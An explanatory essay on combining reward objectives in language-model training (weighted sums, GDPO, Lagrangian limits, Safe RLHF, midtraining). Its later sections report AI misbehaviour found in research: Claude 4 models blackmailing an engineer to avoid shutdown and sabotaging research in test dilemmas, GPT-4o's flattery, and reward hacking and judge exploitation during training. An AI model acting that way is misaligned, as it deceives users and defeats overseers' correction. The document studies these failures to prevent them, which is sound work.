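The evidence from reinforcement learning with language models is more mixed. Lu and Jiang trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine ways to combine the three rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight methods made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, seven methods improved all three qualities, while the fixed weighted sum still lost accuracy. This is some evidence for adaptive methods, but the choice of model made more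 difference than the choice of method, which is a reason to repeat the last part of a sweep on the model the company will release.

Lu and Jiang then built a method that raises an objective's weight only when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. The method raised final accuracy on a test of 500 mathematics problems from 35.8% to 43.5%, but accuracy still ended about ten points below its peak. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also reports that changing the weights during training beat every fixed setting tested. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be concise, and most of the remaining weight went to accuracy.

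A tuned fixed weight is still the sensible place to start, because it takes little compute and anyone can see the priority it sets. An adaptive algorithm may shift priority from the standard to the ratings because the ratings are harder to learn, regardless of whether they should take priority. As a compromise, *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements such as how similar the gradients are in size to choose fixed weights without a full search.

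### Differences that normalisation erases

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model answers each question several times. To get each answer's *advantage*, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

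*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information when the reward is a sum. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for meeting the standard and 1 for pleasing the user, and the assistant writes two answers to a question. If one answer gets 0 points and the other gets 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer gets both points, so training rewards it no more for earning two points than for earning one.

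*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO also gives the same advantage to different combinations of scores with the same total. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.9 on the standard and 0.1 on the ratings has the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 on both. As with the unscaled scores, a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum whatever its nominal weight, because GRPO normalises only after adding (*Decomposer*, 2026).

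Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, also called GDPO, that normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch. In the example, the answer that gets both points now has an advantage of 1.41 before the final rescaling, twice that of an answer that gets one.

Normalising the two rewards separately doesn't recover every difference between answers. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's two normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights every total is still zero, although Liu and colleagues suggest that separate normalisation would help in this case. If an answer that meets the standard should beat one that only pleases the user, the company has to set unequal weights.

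In their experiments, GDPO generally did better than GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained reasoning models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the smallest model's results on AIME, a difficult competition.

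| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| After GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| After GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the model better at these problems. The two larger models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, though less under GDPO.

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar tool-calling experiment on a newer version of the test. GDPO beat GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% against 32.6%), but not on one with 3 billion (35.6% against 36.3%). They suggest that separate normalisation can do harm once a model has nearly mastered one reward, because its answers then differ on that reward only by noise, and normalising scales the noise up to the size of a real signal. In their example, meaningless differences of 0.05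 become advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 produced by a real difference on the other reward.

He and colleagues' own method gives more weight to whichever reward varies more relative to its average. Adding this weighting to the same algorithm raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. It could be risky for the health company. If 99% of answers meet the safety standard and half get a thumbs-up, the standard would receive only 9% of the weight, although the 1% of answers that fail it may include the most dangerous ones. The method also lets designers multiply the weights by fixed priorities, which could offset this.

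Even with good normalisation, changing a weight may affect a model less than its designer expects. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 when training a larger reasoning model. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, because brevity was so much easier to learn than mathematics. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

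Liu and colleagues got a better result by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on the length reward also relaxed the limit steadily. The health company could likewise count a user's approval only when the answer meets the standard, so that a popular but dangerous answer gets no reward.

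### Three combinations in language models

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, is a well-documented example of a weighted sum. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives its objective as

$$\text{average}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\;\text{average}\left[\log \pi(\text{ordinary text})\right]$$

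The first term, $r$, is the score from a reward model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons of answers. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta = 0.02$. The third, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

OpenAI added the text-prediction term because training on human preferences had made the model worse at some standard tests. On DROP, a reading test, the largest model scored 35.3 before this training (when given a few worked examples), 27.8 after training without the term and 33.3 with it. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not reverse the declines, even with $\beta$ at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and it sharply reduced the reward.

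The researchers chose both coefficients by testing a range of values. Human ratings were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. On the smallest model, a $\gamma$ of at least 20 repaired the test results, and 27.8 then worked for all model sizes. The terms have different units, so a $\gamma$ of 27.8 doesn't mean that OpenAI valued text prediction 28 times as much as human preferences.

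Changing the coefficient could not correct a priority built into the human labels. The labellers put helpfulness first when they judged training examples, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the final evaluation used this order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers really cared about.

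To stop its reasoning model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a hand-written term directly to the reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the term was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the term and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the term did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people could read the reasoning more easily.

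A reward's influence also depends on how long it is active. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a later training stage of 1,700 steps that used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that training on these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, with the helpfulness reward rising while performance in programming contests fell.

A third case is closer to the health company's problem because it combines costly human labels with cheap automatic ones. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) scored each step in a mathematical solution using two datasets. One contained human judgements of whether each step was correct, and the other contained automatic labels for whether a model could reach the right final answer from that step. They trained a scorer on each dataset and multiplied the two scores, which is the same as adding their logarithms with equal weights.

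On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the scorer trained on human labels got 57.5 and the one trained on automatic labels got 25.3. Multiplying the two scorers' outputs gave 63.0, and a single model trained on the sum of the two losses got 65.5. Labels that give poor results alone can therefore add useful information to better ones.

Combining scores didn't always help. When Wu and colleagues used the joint model to choose among 64 DeepSeekMath solutions, they got a right answer 62.6% of the time using the score for correct steps alone and 62.2% using the product of the scores. Their automatic labels, unlike user ratings, couldn't reward flattery.

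### Facebook's points for reactions

Facebook set the weights for its News Feed by hand and applied them to billions of interactions. In January 2018, the company announced that it would favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions" between people. The Wall Street Journal described the formula in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5 points, and a substantial comment 30 points. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

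The formula was a written objective, since someone had to decide that a comment was thirty times as meaningful as a like. The likes and comments came from users and counted regardless of motive. A post with four furious comments earned 120 points, more than a post with a hundred likes.

The Washington Post reported on the emoji weights in October 2021, also from leaked documents. Since 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. An employee had warned early on that this could promote spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

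Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions to four likes in 2018. In September 2020, it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. For about three years, the company had used a weight that seems to have had no benefit. Testing a range of weights that included zero, and measuring the quality of posts as well as activity, could have revealed this much sooner.

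### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a written standard that discouraged flattery, but a new signal from users still helped make its model more flattering, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and adherence to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

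The April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In what it called an "early assessment", the company said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

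The explanation is plausible, because new terms can outweigh an old one even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

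Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared the model with the old one seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so the comparisons were a weak check on that reward. None of the tests required for release measured flattery.

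Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers didn't explicitly flag flattery. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

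OpenAI then changed its release rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even when user comparisons look good. The company also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

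These rules concern how OpenAI checks a finished model, and none of them limits the weight of user ratings in training. A health company that adds ratings to an existing reward should also test the combined reward, because a change that looked harmless alone may make the model worse when combined with others. If the company plans three changes, it can train one version with all of them and three more that each leave one out, then have clinicians compare the answers.

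## Making one objective a limit on the other

A company may struggle to say how many thumbs-up are worth one missed emergency, yet find it easier to say how many missed emergencies it will accept. It can then look for the best-rated policy that stays within that limit. If $\bar D$ is the average rating score of a policy's answers, $\bar W$ is their average written score and $c$ is the lowest written score the company will accept, the problem is to

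$$\text{maximise } \bar D \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar W \ge c$$

The company could also swap the two and maximise the written score while keeping the ratings above a floor.

### How training enforces a floor

The usual method is *Lagrangian training*, which turns the floor into a price. The training program adjusts the policy to raise

$$L = \bar D + \lambda\,(\bar W - c)$$

where the price $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. After each round, the program also updates the multiplier:

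$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(c - \bar W)\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy is below the floor and falls while the policy is above it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the company wants 95% of answers to meet its standard, scores each answer 1 or 0, and starts with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$.

| Update | Answers that meet the standard | Distance below the floor | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
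|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.04 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.02 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

After the second update, an answer that fails the standard needs at least 2.4 extra rating points to be worth giving. At that point the method is an ordinary weighted sum with 71% of the weight on the written score, except that the program found this weight after the company chose the floor.

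### Policies that only a limit can select

Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where the first number is the rating score and the second is the written score. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the written score has weight $1-w$, the policies' totals are $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. The first or third total is always at least 5, so no weight selects the middle policy. Maximizing the rating score while requiring a written score of at least 3 does select it, because the first policy fails the requirement and the third has a lower rating score.

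However, a company that assigned each user to one of the two extreme policies by coin toss would average (5, 5), which beats the middle policy on both scores. Using the first policy 70% of the time would give (7, 3), which still meets the floor. The middle policy is therefore the best choice only if mixing is unacceptable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, notes that choosing at random what each customer sees raises questions of accountability and explainability. For example, a patient with chest pain could reasonably object to a 70% chance of getting the policy that scores zero on the medical standard.

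Lagrangian training can miss the middle policy too. With multiplier $\lambda$, the three policies score $10$, $4+4\lambda$ and $10\lambda$, minus the same constant for each. The first scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the third when it is above 1. At exactly 1, those two tie at 10 and the middle policy gets 8. The multiplier may therefore push training back and forth between the extremes. To find a policy like the middle one, the company can measure many saved versions of its assistant, discard those below the floor and keep the best-rated of the rest. In the weight sweep from the previous section, a floor of +0.45 on the written score would select the version with a weight of 0.4 on the ratings.

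### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied Lagrangian training to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements. Their annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

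The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the safety data, which gave harmful answers positive costs. They then maximised the reward while keeping the average cost at or below 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the language model to find questions it still handled badly. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original.

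Dai and colleagues compared the first round with seven fixed weights on the cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one objective for the other, and that weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This is decent evidence for the multiplier, but the search was coarse, so a weight between those tested might have matched it. The new attack questions and labels also contributed to the large fall in harmful answers.

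### Limits that stop a proxy in time

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used limits to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as a proxy for true quality. As each reward rose, quality improved and then declined.

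The researchers used the turning points as targets. Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its starting state while holding each reward at its target. It beat a weighted sum that used the best of ten settings, and it held up better when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Targets that accounted for the correlation between the two rewards worked better than targets found for each reward separately.

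The method needs some measure of true quality to find the turning points, which for the health company means clinicians' grades. The multiplier can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method and found that the function bounding the multipliers kept them high for too long after the model had met its targets. Replacing that function with a simple cut-off worked.

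Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the usual guarantees cover the average of the policies produced during training, not the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops an update meant to fix this. Whichever update the company uses, it should test the exact model it plans to release.

### Limits on how often something goes wrong

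In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) state each limit as a rate, which is easier to interpret than an average penalty of −3. They trained a model to plan car journeys and required it to avoid collisions, stay on drivable ground and keep to the correct direction of travel in 99% of cases. The table shows results on real scenes.

| Training method | Stayed on drivable ground | Overall driving score |
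|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| No reward after any serious breach | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| Limits of 99% | 92.8% | 0.774 |

The limits worked best, but the car made less progress along its route than before and still missed the 99% target. Withholding all reward after a breach performed badly, probably because every failure then scored the same.

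The multipliers worked properly only when the researchers normalised the scores separately before combining them, as GDPO does. When they combined the scores first, the model stayed on drivable ground only 88.7% of the time, even though the multiplier for that limit had risen almost to its maximum.

They also trained models to give short answers to school mathematics problems, with limits on correctness and format. Their largest model got 88.7% of the problems right, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long as GDPO's. The minimum set for correctness had stopped the model from shortening its answers at the expense of accuracy.

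### Choosing the limit

An objective makes a good limit if the company can say how much of it is enough. Clinicians can set an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, but they would struggle to say when an explanation is clear enough. The company also has to consider which objective training will push hardest. If it maximises ratings, the assistant may flatter users as much as the standard allows. If it instead maximises an LLM judge's score for meeting the standard, the assistant may exploit the judge, though a minimum rating could stop it from hedging every sentence.

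For the health assistant, it is probably best to limit missed emergencies and false claims, choose among the remaining answers by their ratings, and use a KL penalty to curb flattery. If the company doesn't trust either score on answers very different from those its assistant gives today, it could follow Moskovitz and colleagues by setting a target for each score and staying as close as possible to the current model while meeting both.

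The company should set the floor at a level it would be content with, because training tends to push the result down to the floor. In a simple grid world, Girgis and colleagues set a 1% limit on how often an agent could step on lava and the same limit on how often it could run low on battery. As the multipliers adjusted, both rates rose towards that limit.

The company must also be able to check whether the model meets the floor. If clinicians grade 100 emergency answers and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 answers without a failure.

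Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a check into training. They train against a stricter limit than the one they need, then test the model on held-out questions. If the upper end of the margin of error on the average cost exceeds the real limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In one trial at each of five limits, this method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores and assumes users keep asking the same kinds of questions.

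### Strict priority

A company might want the written standard to take absolute priority over ratings. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines such an ordering. The program finds the policies that score highest on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second, and so on, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then second.

Under strict priority, the second objective hardly ever matters when scores vary continuously, because exact ties are rare. If one assistant meets the standard in 95.1% of answers and pleases 40% of users, and another meets it in 95.0% and pleases 80%, strict priority selects the first, though a hundred graded answers could not establish that it is better on the standard. The practical remedy is to treat every policy above some threshold as equally good on the first objective, which reintroduces a floor. Tercan and Prabhu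 (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for such orderings lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal.

The ordering is easy to get wrong when it is written as a single reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, and a judge marks each idea on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the published formula counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine, to give the model more guidance early in training. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7. Meeting a fourth primary criterion lowers its score to 4, and meeting all nine criteria raises it only to 5.

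If each primary criterion is worth 5 points and each secondary one is worth 1, four secondary points can't make up for a missing primary criterion. But training maximises the average score, so it would still favour a 10% risk of missing a primary criterion in return for a guaranteed secondary point, because the risk lowers the average by half a point and the secondary point raises it by one.

### Ways a limit can fail

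**A floor can be impossible to reach.** If no policy meets the standard in more than 93% of answers, the multiplier in the earlier example rises by at least 0.2 at every update. After another hundred updates it passes 22, which leaves the ratings less than 5% of the weight, and the policy still misses the floor. A multiplier that keeps climbing while the written score stays flat suggests this problem. Training once on the written objective alone gives a rough estimate of the highest score the policy can reach. Two limits can also be reachable separately but not together, such as catching 99% of emergencies and needlessly referring fewer than 1% of other users.

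**A limit on average cost can allow harmful answers.** *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. The researchers replaced each negative cost with zero, so that an extremely safe answer can't offset a harmful one. They tested this on a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit made the model no safer, while their version reduced the number of unsafe answers. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also sets a limit for each training example.

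Pass-or-fail scores can hide breaches too. If 1% of questions concern emergencies, an assistant could fail every one of those and still meet a 99% pass-rate floor across all questions. The company therefore needs a separate floor for emergencies.

Some failures are also much worse than others. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of harm scores by comparing it with the starting model's. One version counts only the answers with the highest harm scores. It produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but was less helpful and had a slightly higher average harm score. The harm-scoring model used in training also scored these answers. On a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this version beat Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and lost in 25%, a difference that could easily be chance.

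According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safer alternative. GPT-5 was more helpful than o3, an earlier model. It also did better on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and its mistakes were less severe.

**The policy can exploit errors in the measure used to enforce the limit.** The cost models that Dai and colleagues used in training correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that strong optimisation can turn small errors in a proxy into systematic exploitation. This risk arises whenever breaking the limit would earn better ratings, because an answer that breaks it but is wrongly classified as acceptable gets those ratings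 without a penalty.

Suppose the LLM judge never flags a good answer, and it flags 1% of all answers as breaking the standard. If it catches 90% of bad answers, the true rate is about 1.1%. If training has shifted the assistant toward the kinds of bad answer that the judge misses, so that the judge now catches only 20% of bad answers, the true rate is 5%. The judge flags 1% of answers in both cases. Clinicians who graded 100 new answers that the judge had passed would probably find about four failures in the second case and none in the first.

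## Training on one objective after the other

Weights and limits keep both objectives active throughout training, but most developers of language models also train in stages. They first train the model to predict huge amounts of text (*pretraining*), then use smaller sets of demonstrations, preferences and rewards that are closer to what they want (*post-training*). *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 550 billion tokens of text, then on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The health company could likewise start with text, continue with ratings and finish with its written standard. A hundred grades are too few to teach a model medicine, but they may help it choose between answers it can already write.

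### Why the order matters

The first stage determines which answers the second can easily reach. Suppose that after pretraining the assistant gives a certain good answer once in a million attempts. This answer has only a 10% chance of appearing at all in 100,000 attempts during later training, and training can't reward an answer that never appears. Raising its probability to 50% would also require a KL divergence of about 6.2 from the pretrained model, compared with 1.6 for an answer that started at 1%.

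Each switch can also undo earlier learning. Take a model with two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, both 0 after the first stage. The first objective's loss includes $a^2$, and the second objective's loss is $(a-1)^2$. If each step of the second stage covers a tenth of the remaining distance, then after $k$ steps

$$a = 1 - 0.9^k$$

After 7 steps $a$ is 0.52, close to the 0.5 that an equally weighted sum of the two losses would give. After 22 steps $a$ is 0.90, and the first loss has risen from 0 to 0.81. This rise in the first loss is called *forgetting*. The length of the second stage therefore acts as a weight, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

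Meanwhile $b$ hasn't changed, because the second loss doesn't depend on it. Later training of an assistant can likewise leave some of its behavior unchanged. If all the clinicians' examples are chats about symptoms, the assistant may still follow habits from pretraining when it books appointments or sends emails. Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

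### Values in the pretraining text

One response is to include values from the start. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining by adding markers showing what kind of text follows. The model can then learn from bad text without treating it as an example to copy.

Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only what the pretraining text contained about AI. They asked each version, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. They had based the documents they added to the pretraining text on some of these scenarios and used none of the others.

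| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios used for the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. After identical post-training, and when instructed to behave well, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, while the other model averaged 49%.

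The documents can be added late in training. Without the instruction, the post-trained model that had seen them throughout made harmful choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw about a tenth as many, in the last 1% of its training before post-training. A company could therefore try the method on an existing model.

These results come from small models answering two-option questions, with one training run per version. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Exposure to the subject, even through bad examples, may make later safety training easier.

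### Documents between pretraining and fine-tuning

*Midtraining* is training on extra documents after the main pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations or tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used documents about compassion, suggests that material learned last may have a stronger effect, but that mixing it in throughout pretraining might work even better.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved AIs, using 340 million tokens each, and trained a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original two-option questions, the good documents still helped and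 the bad ones still did harm, but by less. On most tests in realistic chats, both sets of documents gave similar scores, at or above those of the version without documents. On agentic tasks, the averages did not differ significantly.

Those documents told stories about AIs, while the ones in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) explain a specification. They are set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on the same amount about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, and tested them on cases where it was not.

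| Fine-tuning examples | Charter model follows the charter | Profit model picks the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% fit only the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

The documents determined which motive the model followed when the examples fit both equally well, but 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the result. The other 8,028 examples still fit both motives, so only the 164 could teach the model which to follow, and they all favoured the same one.

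The reversed model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If a health company taught its assistant the standard and then trained it on ratings, 2% of which favoured reassurance over urgent care, the assistant could follow the ratings instead of the standard in those cases. The company would notice nothing wrong if it asked the assistant about the standard.

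The documents also helped only moderately with rules that the model had read about but never practised. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the larger model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models followed the unpractised rules less often as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

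The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In another model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and their fictional task is simple. But a real training pipeline is likely to contain some contrary examples, probably more than anyone has counted.

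### A value signal only in the last stage

Changing a few per cent of the data in the last stage of training can also do good. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run with invented conversations. Each conversation tests one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, and comes with criteria for grading the answer. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same computing power on standard data alone.

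The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and the losses on three. In another run, the 5% came entirely from health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and cheating in code. When the researchers excluded health and science conversations instead, the model still improved on nine of ten health tests.

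The researchers also tried to undo the training by teaching the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model kept more of its good behaviour than the comparison model did, but the researchers have not isolated the reason.

This is encouraging for the health company, whose written standard concerns a single field. But the experiment measures what the extra 5% adds to values the model may already have had from earlier stages, and doesn't compare a late signal with an early one. Of the experiments here, only the one by Tice and colleagues varies the timing while keeping the type of document and the tests the same. They found little difference after post-training.

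### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares many kinds of training data for fixing one failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, but in the dilemmas they acted on their own with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

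Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained models they were built from. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included anything written about the dilemmas after publication. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

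| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with more explanation of the AI's ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action, yet the rate fell by only a third. Adding reasons lowered it far more. The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although it contained only conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

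The difference was larger on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, training on cases like the test can stop a model from misbehaving in the test without fixing its behaviour elsewhere.

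The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. This step resembles constitutional AI. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers also tried using the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training to select good responses to the lookalike dilemmas. This worked even less well than selection by an LLM judge, which had produced the 15% in the table. They think the reward model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations.

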